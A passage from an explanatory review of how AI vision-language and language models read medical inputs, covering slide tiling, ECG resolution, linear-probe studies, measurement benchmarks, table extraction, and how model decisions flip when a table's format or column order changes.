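For GPT-6 Astra's original setting, the user would have to shrink the slide first, because OpenAI's system rejects an image with too many patches instead of resizing it. Even a 6,000 by 6,000 image is too large for GPT-5.6 at that setting, according to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*. A nucleus three pixels wide appears as a dot with no visible internal structure. The newer limits help much more with the ECG, where the two intervals now differ by 10 to 12 pixels.

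### Cutting a slide into tiles

The alternative is to cut the full-resolution slide into separate images, called tiles. Tiles 896 pixels wide would form a 90-by-67 grid of 6,030 tiles. At 256 tokens each, they would take up about 1.5 million tokens. GPT-6 Astra could take the same slide as 169 larger images, but these would contain about 4.7 million patches, and the total would still have to fit the model's context limit.

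MedGemma 1.5 accepts at most 126 tiles per slide, or 32,256 tokens. Its software finds the tissue and picks one of three magnifications at random (5×, 10× or 20×). If that magnification gives more than 126 tissue tiles, the software keeps a random selection. Assuming the usual convention that 0.25 micrometres per pixel corresponds to 40×, the example slide would come out as follows if tissue covered all of it.

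| Magnification | Tiles in slide | Share kept | Width of nucleus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 108 | 100% | 5 px |
| 10× | 391 | 32% | 10 px |
| 20× | 1,530 | 8% | 20 px |

Real slides contain a lot of empty glass. If tissue covered a third of this one, there would be about 510 tiles at 20×, and the software would keep a quarter of them. A small cancer within one tile would have a one-in-four chance of reaching the model.

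Tiling also breaks up the tissue. The tiles do not overlap, so a gland on a border is split between two images. MedGemma's software keeps the selected tiles in their original order, but the gaps between them are random, so the order alone does not show which tiles were neighbours. Whole-slide systems try to avoid these losses by summarising every tile or by choosing where to zoom in.

### What a patch can still encode

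In the ECG calculation, the difference between PR intervals of 180 ms and 220 ms is smaller than a patch, but a model may still be able to tell them apart because a patch can contain detail much finer than its own width. If the start of a QRS complex moves from the third pixel column of a patch to the seventh, the pixel values change, and the encoder can produce a different vector. Even a shift of half a pixel can change the shades of grey along the line's edge.

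At 896 pixels, each pixel spans 11 ms, so a two-pixel error in placing a boundary can push a PR interval of 180 ms past the 200 ms threshold. The start of the P wave is also hard to locate, because the wave rises gradually from the baseline. A P wave of 0.1 millivolts is only 1 mm high on standard paper, or 3.6 pixels at this size. To measure the interval, the model has to combine the positions of two patches with the positions of the boundaries inside them. A vision encoder could learn to preserve all this information, but training it to match pictures with captions does little to encourage that.

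A model can instead receive the signal as numbers. At 500 readings per second, 40 ms spans 20 voltage readings. A time-series encoder groups successive readings into segments and turns each segment into a vector, much as a vision encoder does with patches. This avoids loss from printing, scanning and resizing, although the encoder can still blur a boundary when it compresses a segment. The model also needs the sampling rate, just as a doctor needs the paper speed.

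Some ECG models have encoders built for raw signals. Writing the readings out as text is a poor substitute. The 60,000 readings of a 12-lead recording would take at least as many tokens, and Xu and colleagues suggested that general models' training data contains few such lists.

### Why tables lose less

A printed potassium value of 5.8 consists of three characters from a small set of high-contrast shapes. A model that recognises a blurred 8 recovers the value exactly, but recognising a blurred nucleus does not restore its outline. General training data also contains far more printed text and tables than tissue slides or ECGs.

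Resolution still matters when a table is supplied as an image. If an A4 page is shrunk to 896 pixels high, digits in 10-point type are seven or eight pixels tall and the decimal point is about one pixel wide. Losing the decimal point would turn 5.8 into 58. Claude's current limits allow the same page to be about 2,300 pixels high, with digits about 19 pixels tall.

Supplying the table as text avoids the problem, but the conversion can discard information in the layout, such as red type for abnormal results or the alignment that matches a value to its column. When a PDF contains embedded text, Gemini 3 and 4 can receive that text along with the page image. Photographs and plain scans have no embedded text. Google says reading quality for standard documents usually stops improving at 560 visual tokens per page.

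Models extract data from laboratory reports well but imperfectly. The *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* gives F1 scores for three collections of PDF reports. F1 falls when a model misses an item or extracts a wrong one. MedGemma 1.5 scored 91, 71 and 64, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 93, 90 and 81. Both models scored lowest on synthetic reports based on various American templates. Misreading a digit and putting a correct value under the wrong test name both lower F1, so these scores do not measure loss of visual detail alone.

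### Is the information missing or unused?

When a detail survives resizing and the model still answers wrongly, researchers can look for the detail inside the model with a linear probe. They freeze the model, record a vector *h* for each example and train a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from it:

*p* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Training adjusts only the weights *W* and the constants *b*, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The probe can do little more than add up weighted entries of the vector, so if it succeeds, the vector must contain something that predicts the answer in a form that a linear classifier can use. That may be the relevant finding or something that tends to occur with it. If the probe fails, the information may be missing or present in a form that a linear classifier cannot use.

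Takeda and Sakai tested the vision encoders themselves by extracting vectors for eight sets of medical images and training linear classifiers on those vectors. The table shows test accuracy on the two sets of microscope images, one of benign and malignant breast tissue and the other of 29 classes of cervical cells.

| Encoder | Main training material | Breast tissue | Cervical cells |
|---|---|---|---|
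| UNI | Pathology | 91% | 62% |
| CONCH | Pathology | 89% | 59% |
| MedSigLIP, used in MedGemma | Mixed medical | 87% | 64% |
| LLM2CLIP | General | 87% | 60% |
| CLIP (L/14) | General | 84% | 58% |
| VGG16, an older image classifier | General | 82% | 51% |

General encoders therefore preserve most of the information needed to separate benign from malignant tissue in region images. Pathology encoders preserve somewhat more, but a gap of two to seven points is too small to explain why a VLM would fail badly at this task. The 29-class result is less reassuring, since even the best encoder allowed only 64% accuracy. The study used only region images, so it did not test how much information is lost when a whole slide is shrunk or some of its tiles are dropped.

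Takeda and Sakai conclude that a better text encoder during training matters more than additional medical images. Their evidence is weak because the encoders they compared also differ in size, resolution and training data. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (Zhong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides broader support for the finding that general encoders retain useful medical information. In its tests, general models with a small trained classifier often matched or beat the best medical models used without one.

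Encoders also preserve printed text, whether or not it is relevant. Takeda and Sakai found that vectors from a set of breast ultrasound images clustered by whether the word "Breast" or "Axilla" (armpit) appeared on the image. A classifier trained to identify tumours based its decision partly on those words. The abstract describes general models as particularly vulnerable, but the results section reports no significant difference between general and medical models.

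In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) examined a later stage, the language model itself. They gave VLMs an image, a question and the answer options, and recorded the vector at the last input position in each layer. They then trained probes on these vectors, using up to 1,000 labelled examples. Any information about the image in the vectors must have passed through the encoder and the connector. For two models, they also trained probes on inputs with blank images, using two sets of radiology questions, SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

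| Model | Question set | Model's own answers | Probe | Probe, blank images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | PathVQA | 59.8% | 86.2% | – |
| | SLAKE | 69.9% | 82.4% | 67.2% |
| | VQA-RAD | 68.1% | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PathVQA | 58.6% | 86.2% | – |
| | SLAKE | 76.6% | 84.1% | 67.7% |
| | VQA-RAD | 69.6% | 75.3% | 68.4% |

The probes beat the models' own answers every time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is getting information the models already represent into their answers. Some of the loss clearly occurs at the output. The accuracy of InternVL3-1B, a small model, changed by 10.5 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last, and the order of the options has nothing to do with vision.

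However, the probes had an advantage because they learned from labelled examples which answers tend to go with which questions. On VQA-RAD, a probe that never received a real image did about as well as the full model did with one. The difference between the two probe columns, 7 to 16 points, is a fairer measure of visual information. The image does reach the language model, but the gap between the probe and the model's own answers overstates how much visual information goes unused.

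The evidence for this conclusion is even weaker in pathology. PathVQA has the widest gap but no blank-image result, and the larger model in *PathoJev* scored 86.2% on PathVQA without images. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned VLMs on each question set and then trained probes on part of the same data, the probes still led on SLAKE (84.7% against 79.5%) and VQA-RAD (70.3% against 59.5%), but no longer on PathVQA. Much of the original PathVQA gap may have come from patterns in the questions.

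They also compared 14 medical models with the general models they came from. The general model's probe did better in six of the 14 pairs. Medical training raised probe accuracy by 0.8 points on average, but the gain disappears when one pair is excluded. The medical model in that pair, MediX-R1-2B, had trained on questions from all three sets.

For MedGemma 1.5, Google kept the vision encoder of the first MedGemma frozen and trained the language model further. Accuracy on photographs of the retina rose from 64.9% to 76.8%. In a task that involved drawing boxes around structures on chest X-rays, the average overlap with the correct boxes rose from 3.1% to 38.0%. If these improvements came from better use of the image, the encoder's output already contained the necessary information. However, some of the improvement on X-rays may not depend on the image, since the heart and lungs are in roughly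 the same place on most of them.

### Measuring sizes and angles

A model can recognise a type of tissue despite some blur, but measurement depends on exact positions. *MedVision* (Yao, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested VLMs on measuring lesions, distances and angles in medical scans. Its prompts gave the pixel size, corrected for each model's image resizing, so that the model could convert pixels to millimetres.

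Without further training, the models' estimates of lesion size were off by an average of 50% to 117% of the true size. Their estimates of angles between landmarks on skull X-rays were off by 30 to 66 degrees, and they often gave the same few values for different images. The study predates the current models, but the developers of those models still warn of similar weaknesses. OpenAI says its models struggle with precise localisation and are unsuitable for specialised medical images such as CT scans. Anthropic says Claude's coordinates are approximate.

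Yao and colleagues then fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on about 5,000 examples per task. The error in lesion size fell to about 30%, and the error in angles to about 4 degrees. For distances on skull X-rays, the smaller model's error fell from 80% to 5.4%. The images were the same as before, so resizing cannot have been the main reason for the original failures. The fine-tuning may have changed the encoder as well as the language model, so the result does not show which one caused the failures. Skull dimensions also vary little between people, so a model could reduce its error considerably just by learning typical values.

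In a separate test, the fine-tuned models still located healthy structures much better than lesions, and Yao and colleagues identified targets covering less than 5% of the image as the bottleneck. They did not test ECGs, but the size of the errors suggests how accurately a model would need to measure a PR interval. A 30% error could put a 220 ms interval anywhere from 154 to 286 ms, while a 5.4% error would keep it between 208 and 232 ms, so the model would correctly call it prolonged.

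## Tables and diagrams: accurate reading and unstable decisions

Reading a table of laboratory results takes much less visual judgement than reading a tissue slide, and models find values in tables almost perfectly. They do worse when they have to compare a value, such as a potassium result of 5.8 mmol/l, with a reference range or an earlier result, follow a treatment flowchart from the value to an action, or predict from the whole row of results whether the patient will survive. Many of their decisions also change when someone rewrites the table without changing its contents.

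### Finding a value

*How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on the vital signs of 200 patients from MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records. Some questions only required the model to return one measurement, such as the heart rate at a given time. GPT-5 answered all of these correctly when the records came as JSON, a format that lists each value after its label, and 98.75% correctly when the same values came in the wording of doctors' notes.

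Accuracy also stays high on long records if the model can take in the whole record. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B scored 96.4% on the shortest quarter of patient records and 93.8% on the longest. Llama-Poro-2-70B fell from 92.6% to 6.2% because the longest records exceeded its input limit.

Finding every relevant item is harder than finding one. In *Serialisation Strategy Matters*, Pator (2026) gave five open models the prescription records of 200 simulated patients and asked for all active medicines. The largest, Llama 3.3 70B, reached an F1 score of 0.996 with the best layout. Smaller models missed medicines more often than they invented them, and missed many more when patients took over seven to ten medicines. Those patients are the most at risk from such mistakes.

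If the table is a photograph or PDF, software or the model itself must first convert it to text. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists typical conversion errors: two rows merge, "mg/dL" disappears, 13.8 becomes 14, or a label that covers several rows, such as "Lipid panel", goes missing. *MedRepBench* (2025) found that open models without separate text-recognition software still had trouble extracting fields from images of Chinese medical reports. Even Gemini 3 Pro, as described earlier, makes errors on PDF laboratory reports.

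### Comparing and counting

In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, accuracy fell when a question involved several values. For comparison questions, the model had to state when a vital sign first crossed a threshold or reached its highest or lowest value. For counting questions, it had to give the number of records that met a condition. The table shows accuracy for records formatted as JSON and as doctors' notes.

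| Task | GPT-5, JSON | GPT-5, notes | GPT-4.1-mini, JSON | GPT-4.1-mini, notes | Qwen3-8B reasoning, JSON | Qwen3-8B reasoning, notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a value | 100% | 98.8% | 100% | 96.3% | 100% | 87.9% |
| Arithmetic | 97.3% | 93.5% | 96.7% | 92.5% | 97.2% | 94.3% |
| Comparison | 86.7% | 72.2% | 95.3% | 83.0% | 94.3% | 77.3% |
| Counting | 78.6% | 62.2% | 82.6% | 71.6% | 76.6% | 63.2% |

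With JSON, misread values cannot explain the decline, since the same models retrieve single values perfectly. But small errors add up over many records, and a patient in this test had up to 50. A model that judges each record correctly 99% of the time judges 20 in a row correctly only 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time. GPT-5 scored surprisingly low on comparison, below two smaller models. Answers had to match a date and time exactly, so the way GPT-5 formatted its answers may partly explain its score. None of the 17 models is newer than GPT-5, and current models may do better.

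Studies of whole patient records also show lower scores on questions with more steps. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), the share of relevant facts that models recovered was 10 to 20 percentage points lower when a question required several linked steps. Models had particular difficulty with conditions that changed over time.

Basu (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, found that GPT-5.4's score fell from 37.8% on one-step questions to 23.5% on those with four or more steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 30.6% to 17.6%. The scores are low partly because Basu cut every record to 8,000 characters. In an audit, 79% of the one-step questions were judged answerable from the shortened records, compared with 93–95% of the others, so the cut cannot explain the decline. The grading might explain it, because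 many of the hardest questions required summaries, which are harder to match to a reference answer than a single fact.

Outside medicine, *TeleTables* (2026) found the same pattern in telecommunications standards. General models scored 85–92% when given the table, but their scores fell as questions required more reasoning steps.

### Following a flowchart

*Arrow-Guided VLM* (Omasa, Koshihara and Morishige, 2025) tested a vision-language model on 90 questions about 30 non-medical flowcharts. The model answered 80% correctly from the image alone. Accuracy rose to 89% when separate software detected the arrows and listed which boxes they joined, so part of the difficulty was identifying the connections. With this help, the model answered all 30 questions about the next step correctly, up from 25. Questions about the preceding step remained difficult.

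The British potassium guideline shows why working backwards may be harder. For a patient with a result of 6.7 mmol/l, a model follows one arrow straight to the hospital box. But at least two routes lead to that box, through a severe result or through a mild one combined with acute illness. To explain why a patient is there, the model has to find every arrow that ends at the box and check which route fits.

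Medical studies have mostly tested whether models can follow a guideline's logic without having to read its diagram. *MedGUIDE* (2025) converts guideline diagrams into JSON trees before using them to write questions. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), researchers turned diagnostic algorithms into decision trees, proofread them by hand and hid the last one to four facts on a path, so that the model had to ask for those facts. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model a guideline and a patient case, then compares each of the model's steps with the correct path, which reveals when a model reaches the right treatment through incorrect steps.

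Models can also fail to follow the logic when no image is involved. According to *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026), they may choose paths that break a guideline's rules even when the patient's condition and disease stage are identical. The closest evidence on medical diagrams presented as images is GPT-5.6's score of 71.9% in the Polish examination, which covered diagrams of all kinds.

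### Predicting an outcome from a row

A model that predicts an outcome from a table can't look up the answer in a cell. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) compared methods on four prediction tasks using MIMIC-IV records. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where 0.5 is chance. A language model with no training on the task scored between 0.53 and 0.63, while XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, scored between 0.71 and 0.87.

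A language model that the researchers trained on health records and then on each task had the best results on all four tasks. Its AUROC for predicting death in intensive care was 0.887, but this fell to 0.772 when they replaced the written descriptions in the records with clinical codes. Wording therefore helps a language model predict, but a model that depends on wording may also change its prediction when the wording changes.

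*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 15 medical datasets without letting them reason in writing. Gemma 4 31B scored 80.1% on clinical judgements from text but 58.1% on assessments from physiological measurements. Jev, a typed decision model (a language model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text), did even worse on the measurements. On a dataset of fetal heart-rate measurements, two versions of Jev scored 20.7% and 27.6%, while always choosing the most common class would have scored 53.5%.

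### Rewriting a table without changing the facts

Some changes to a table should leave the answer alone, while others should alter it or stop the model from answering.

| Change | Example for a potassium of 5.8 mmol/l | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Format | A sentence instead of a labelled field | Same answer |
| Row or column order | Potassium after sodium instead of before it | Same answer |
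| Variable name | "K" instead of "potassium" | Same answer |
| Digits | 5.80 instead of 5.8 | Same answer |
| Wrong unit | 5.8 mg/dl | Query the unit |
| Missing value | An empty cell | Report that the result is missing |
| Shifted column | 5.8 beside "chloride" | Repair the table if the error is certain, otherwise stop |

Rounding is a harmless change only if it doesn't move a value across a threshold. A potassium of 5.46 is below the British threshold for hyperkalaemia, but rounded to 5.5 it meets the threshold.

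*Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (Zhang, Ye and Zha, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of whether harmless changes to a request alter a model's decisions. It compares four decision models, including Jev, with three ordinary language models, including GPT-6 Luna. One task was to classify 3,481 rows from ten public datasets, including one on blood donation, but this was not a clinical test. The original request gave each row as a list of numbers, with the column names and descriptions supplied separately.

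| Change to the request | Row classifications that changed |
|---|---|
| List, sentences, JSON or Markdown table instead of bare numbers | 12–21% |
| Columns shuffled or reversed | 15–23% |
| At least one of six table rewrites | 32–43% |
| Same request sent again, open models only | 2–9% |

GPT-6 Luna had the highest figure, 43%, but this is inflated because the researchers ran that model with random sampling, so some of its answers would have changed anyway. Random variation cannot explain the results for the open models, though. The problem hardly showed in overall scores, which changed by less than a point for some models and by no more than 7 points for any.

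Most of the flips occur in borderline cases. Suppose a decision model gives its preferred answer probability *p*₁ and the runner-up *p*₂. The margin is *m* = ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂. If a rewrite shifts the margin by *s*, the decision flips when *m* + *s* < 0. Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give a margin of 0.20, so a shift of −0.3 reverses the decision. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a margin of 2.94, and the same shift leaves the decision unchanged. For the decision models, flip rates predicted from the margin alone matched the observed rates.

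A decision model's probability can therefore warn of an unstable answer. Among the quarter of rows with the highest probability, at most 3.1% got a different answer under at least one rewrite of the table. An ordinary language model's stated confidence was far less useful, since rewrites changed the answers for 22–27% of the quarter it rated highest.

A rewrite can also introduce a mistake. *LLM4CKD* (2026), a study of screening for chronic kidney disease, presents each patient as a list or as sentences. In its printed examples, the list has "History of diabetes: No", but the sentences state that the patient has diabetes. Zhang and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by checking that they could recover the original request from each rewrite.

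Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, removed any doubt about the facts by using artificial data from a known formula:

*Y* = β₁*X*₁ + β₂*X*₂ + … + β₁₀*X*₁₀ + noise

GPT-4o-mini predicted *Y*, either from examples in the prompt or after fine-tuning on 4,000 rows. The researchers then altered details irrelevant to the formula and measured how much the model's average error changed, as a percentage of the original error. The table gives the results for normally distributed variables.

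| Change | 10 to 500 examples in the prompt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26–29% | 2.2% |
| Order of examples | 10–34% | 5.1% |
| Format | 6–8% | 23.8% |
| Column order | 0.1–12% | 0.1% |
| Number of decimal places | 0.3–6% | 0.1% |

With a different distribution and ten examples, renaming the variables changed the error by 82%. Fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to names but more sensitive to format. The study used artificial numbers and a small, older model, so its percentages are weak evidence of how current models perform on patient data. It also measured only average error, which can stay the same while individual predictions change in opposite directions.

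The clearest result for medical data comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who compared JSON with doctors' notes. GPT-5 scored 14 points lower on comparison and 16 points lower on counting when it read the notes, although the values were meant to be identical. However, an audit found errors in 4 of 100 rewritten samples, and such errors would affect a count over many records more than a single lookup. The notes were also twice as long as the JSON. In a more controlled test, the researchers changed one feature of a fixed sentence at a time. Abbreviations and missing units caused most of the errors, while the order of the measurements and the punctuation made almost no difference.

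Pator found a larger effect of format on medicine lists, but the layouts also differed in content. Mistral-7B's F1 score rose from 0.72 with JSON to 0.91 with sentences, but the sentences came under a heading that identified the active medicines, which was what the model had to determine. Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with JSON than with sentences. With a plain timeline, it produced a perfect list for 174 of the 200 patients and got nothing right for 25. Pator attributes this to difficulty with dates, but the all-or-nothing result looks more like a failure to produce the list at all.

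Du and colleagues kept the medical information the same but relabelled the answer options, reordered them, or turned each one into a yes-or-no question. On average, these changes reversed 7.4% of Gemma 4 31B's decisions, 10.7% of Qwen3.8-27B's and 19.0% of those by Baichuan-M3, a medical model. The newer version of Jev reversed 5.7% of its decisions, but its accuracy never changed by more than 0.2 points.

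Wording may affect doctors too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with clinicians on reworded descriptions of patients who needed triage. Model accuracy fell even on cases where the clinicians' majority verdict had not changed. The clinicians' accuracy on those cases changed by at most 2.7 points, partly because the cases were chosen for their unchanged verdicts. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a study of an appendicitis system, also found that language models were sensitive to the order of sentences in a patient's notes.

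### Why order matters to a model that reads a sequence

A language model receives a table as one long sequence of tokens. In most current models, each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for a potassium value can therefore reflect the patient's kidney function if creatinine comes before potassium, but not if it comes after. Later tokens can draw on both values in either order, so the model may still reach the same answer, but through a different calculation.

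Linear regression gives the same prediction for any column order, because each coefficient belongs to a particular variable and the order of the terms doesn't change their sum. A language model would have to learn from examples that order is irrelevant, and a table with only ten columns has 10! = 3,628,800 possible column orders.

In Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. Examples at the beginning and end of the prompt received more weight than those in the middle, as did variables at the beginning and end of each example. When the researchers shuffled the variables, the same positions still received more weight. This is a plausible explanation for the unstable predictions, but the researchers did not show that evening out the weights would remove the instability.

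Telling the model to ignore the order of examples does not reliably reduce the effect of order. When the prompt to GPT-4o-mini stated that the examples were in no particular order, the effect of reversing them fell from 69% to 44% with ten examples but rose from 2% to 6% with 500.

The effect of order varies greatly between tests. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), models processed many non-medical items at once, and every model's accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangement. The researchers designed those arrangements around the items' labels, so a random shuffle would probably have a smaller effect. In contrast, *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) found that the order in which a model read pairs of patients barely affected how accurately it ranked their risk of death in intensive care. The share of pairs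 ranked correctly changed by about 0.001. Like overall accuracy, that share could stay steady even if individual comparisons flipped.

Researchers have also tried to build the structure of a table into the model. TabPFN, a model made for tables, lets each cell draw on the other cells in its row and column instead of on the text before it. When Liu and colleagues altered the order or the digits, its average error changed by 0.2–3%. TabPFN was far steadier than GPT-4o-mini but less steady than a random forest, a conventional method whose error changed by no more than 0.15%.

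*RoTA*, by Zeng, Qiu and colleagues (2026), adds structural information to an ordinary language model. A separate encoder produces vectors for the cells, the rows and the columns. For each of these groups *r*, RoTA averages the vectors *H*ᵣ and passes the result through its own trained connector *P*ᵣ:

*z*ᵣ = *P*ᵣ(mean(*H*ᵣ))

The language model receives the three resulting tokens before the text of the table. These tokens come from averages, which don't depend on order, so shuffling cannot change them as long as the underlying vectors stay the same. But the model also reads the table as text, where order still matters. On StructQA, a set of general table questions, RoTA raised accuracy from 59.9% to 65.4% compared with an earlier method that compressed the whole table into one token. When the researchers shuffled both rows and columns in the text, the share of answers that stayed the same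 rose from 50.6% to 55.0%, which means nearly half still changed. The language model was Llama 2, which is several generations old.

A simpler approach is to put every input into a standard order before the model sees it. Clef, one of the decision models that Zhang and colleagues tested, comes with code that sorts the answer options, so their original order cannot affect its decision. A hospital could similarly standardize the column order and format of its laboratory tables. Each patient would then get one answer, but for a borderline patient that answer would still depend on which standard the hospital chose.

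### When the answer should change or stop

A model that ignores its input would pass every test of harmless changes, so a model also has to respond to the changes that matter. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, gives the example of a model that takes a creatinine of 134 µmol/l, which is about 1.5 mg/dl, and puts 134 into a formula designed for mg/dl without converting it. Not every change of unit is dangerous, though. Potassium has the same value in mmol/l and mEq/l, whereas the value for calcium doubles when converted from mmol/l to mEq/l. A model that queried every unfamiliar unit would therefore raise many false alarms.

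*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI agents that retrieve results and place orders. A rule-based checker caught 30% of 60 swapped units, while language models acting as judges caught nearly all of them. This shows that models can detect a wrong unit when their task is to check for errors, but it doesn't show that they detect one while making a diagnosis.

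The same study shows how a missing value can go unnoticed. The original scoring system accepted all 38 runs in which the researchers had deliberately removed a laboratory check. Among 587 unaltered runs, it also accepted 9 in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never retrieved the result that justified the decision. An agent that decides without retrieving such results will eventually withhold a treatment the patient needs.

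Some benchmarks reward guessing. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a set of medical calculations and found questions that could not be answered from the patient's notes, although the official key gave a number. It recommends changing the correct answer to "N/A" and rewarding models that decline to answer. Models may need training to do this. When Du and colleagues replaced the correct option with "none of the above", most models, including accurate and consistent ones, had difficulty recognising that no correct diagnosis was left.

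Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, tested large language models on damaged tables. They made 506 distorted versions of Wikipedia tables, all of which a careful person could repair, and kept the original questions and answers. Some distortions shifted part of a column up or down, or merged or split cells. Others inserted stray characters or gave a column an impossible label, such as a weight in cubic centimetres.

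| Model and input | Intact tables | Distorted tables | Distorted tables, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, text | 81.4% | 60.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.4, text, can run code | 84.0% | 65.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.4, image | 70.4% | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text | 88.0% | 72.5% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, text, can run code | 87.6% | 78.9% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, image | 85.9% | 63.1% | 68.1% |

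The models tended to treat damaged tables as sound, or to discard inconsistent entries instead of repairing them. A warning in the prompt helped, especially when the model could also run code. Vertical shifts remained the hardest errors to handle. Even with a warning and the ability to run code, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered only 57% of the questions involving them.

If the values in a laboratory report shifted down one row, a sodium of 140 could appear beside "potassium" and a potassium of 5.8 beside "chloride". This error is detectable because no living patient has a potassium of 140 mmol/l. But if a normal potassium of 4.2 moved into another patient's row, nothing in the table would look wrong. A second model may not catch the error either. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped columns and rows in a table of research data. Their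 checking model missed all 40 misplaced cells and cited page numbers to support them.

### One patient, two verdicts

Suppose a model decides whether each of 1,000 patients needs urgent treatment. It receives every case in two formats and is 85% accurate with each, so it makes 150 errors per format. If *k* patients get the wrong verdict in both formats, then 150 − *k* get it only in the first and 150 − *k* only in the second. The verdicts therefore conflict for 300 − 2*k* patients.

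| Patients wrong in both formats | Patients with conflicting verdicts | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30% |
| 22 or 23, if errors are independent | about 255 | about 25.5% |
| 75 | 150 | 15% |
| 150 | 0 | 0% |

For 300 patients in the top row of this table, whether the verdict is right depends on the format. Accuracy is 85% in every row, so a hospital that tested both formats and compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that the choice did not matter.

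Unstable decisions can also mislead doctors who repeat tests to see whether a patient is getting better or worse. If a model recommended observation on Monday and urgent treatment on Tuesday, a doctor would reasonably assume that the patient had deteriorated. The cause might instead be a software update that changed how the laboratory exports its results, or a transfer to a hospital with a different system.

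Conflicting answers about a tissue slide or an ECG are partly excusable because experts also disagree, but they are not excusable when the task is to compare a printed potassium value with a fixed threshold. Outcome predictions are less clear-cut, and many of the flips that Zhang and colleagues found were in cases where the data in the row were not enough to determine the answer. But uncertainty about the outcome does not justify an estimate that changes with the format of the data. If a patient's risk of death is 49%, it is 49% whether the data are written as JSON or as a sentence, and a conventional model with fixed coefficients would return the same number for both.

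Tables are therefore a good minimum test for clinical use. They are easy for a model to read, so if its decision changes with a table's layout, the decision depends on something unrelated to the patient. Better perception of slides or traces would not by itself remove that dependence. However, the flip rate on tables does not predict the flip rate on slides, so each type of input needs its own test.

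A hospital can also measure the flip rate without knowing the correct answers. When two formats produce conflicting verdicts on the same case, at least one verdict is wrong, so the two formats' error rates add up to at least the flip rate. If 20% of verdicts change between the formats, their average error rate is at least 10%.

A low flip rate does not show that a model is accurate, since a model that called every patient healthy would never change its verdict. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, 17–23% of the decision models' row classifications and anomaly judgements were wrong and stayed the same in every rewrite of the table. The models were almost as confident in these errors as in their stable correct answers. A hospital needs labelled cases to find such errors, no matter how many table layouts it tries.

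### Whether code should handle the tables instead

One could argue that hospitals should not use language models for tables at all. One line of code compares 5.8 with 5.5 correctly in any column order. For prediction, LightGBM, a conventional method trained on all the labelled rows, achieved a class-averaged F1 score of 80.0 on the row-classification task of Zhang and colleagues. The best language model without examples, GPT-6 Luna, scored 62.5. Trained methods matched or beat the language models once they had about 64 labelled rows. They also run faster, with XGBoost taking 0.21 milliseconds per patient in the MIMIC-IV study.

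The objection is right for a fixed threshold, or for a prediction task with enough labelled patients. It is weaker when there are few labelled cases, and it doesn't apply to language models trained for the task, since one of them beat XGBoost on all four MIMIC-IV tasks.

Code also depends on the table's columns matching their labels. The rule-based checker that missed 70% of the swapped units also missed all 60 wrong codes. Access to code helped both models in the distortion study, but Claude Opus 4.6 still got more than a fifth of the questions about damaged tables wrong, because code that averages a shifted column returns the wrong average.

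Dividing the work between explicit rules and a language model is more promising. *MedDEx*, the system described in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, runs a guideline's rules outside the model and has the model write the recommendation. This improved agreement with the guidelines and cost less than having the model reason through the rules repeatedly. These rules always give the same result for the same disease stage, but if they are given the wrong stage, they will consistently select the wrong treatment.

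## Pathology: from recognising tissue to diagnosing a case

To diagnose a disease from a tissue slide, a pathologist has to find the abnormal area, describe it and rule out the alternatives. Most tests of VLMs cover only part of that work.

### How a pathologist reaches a diagnosis

*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from cases that trainee pathologists study. One case is a malignant phyllodes tumour, a cancer of the breast's connective tissue. The pathologist starts with a slice of the lump in the standard stain, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which colours nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. At low magnification, or low power, the pathologist first judges the architecture, which is the arrangement of the tissue and the shape of the lesion's border. In this tumour, overgrown connective tissue bulges into narrow clefts in broad, leaf-like folds, and the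 tumour's edge pushes irregularly into its surroundings.

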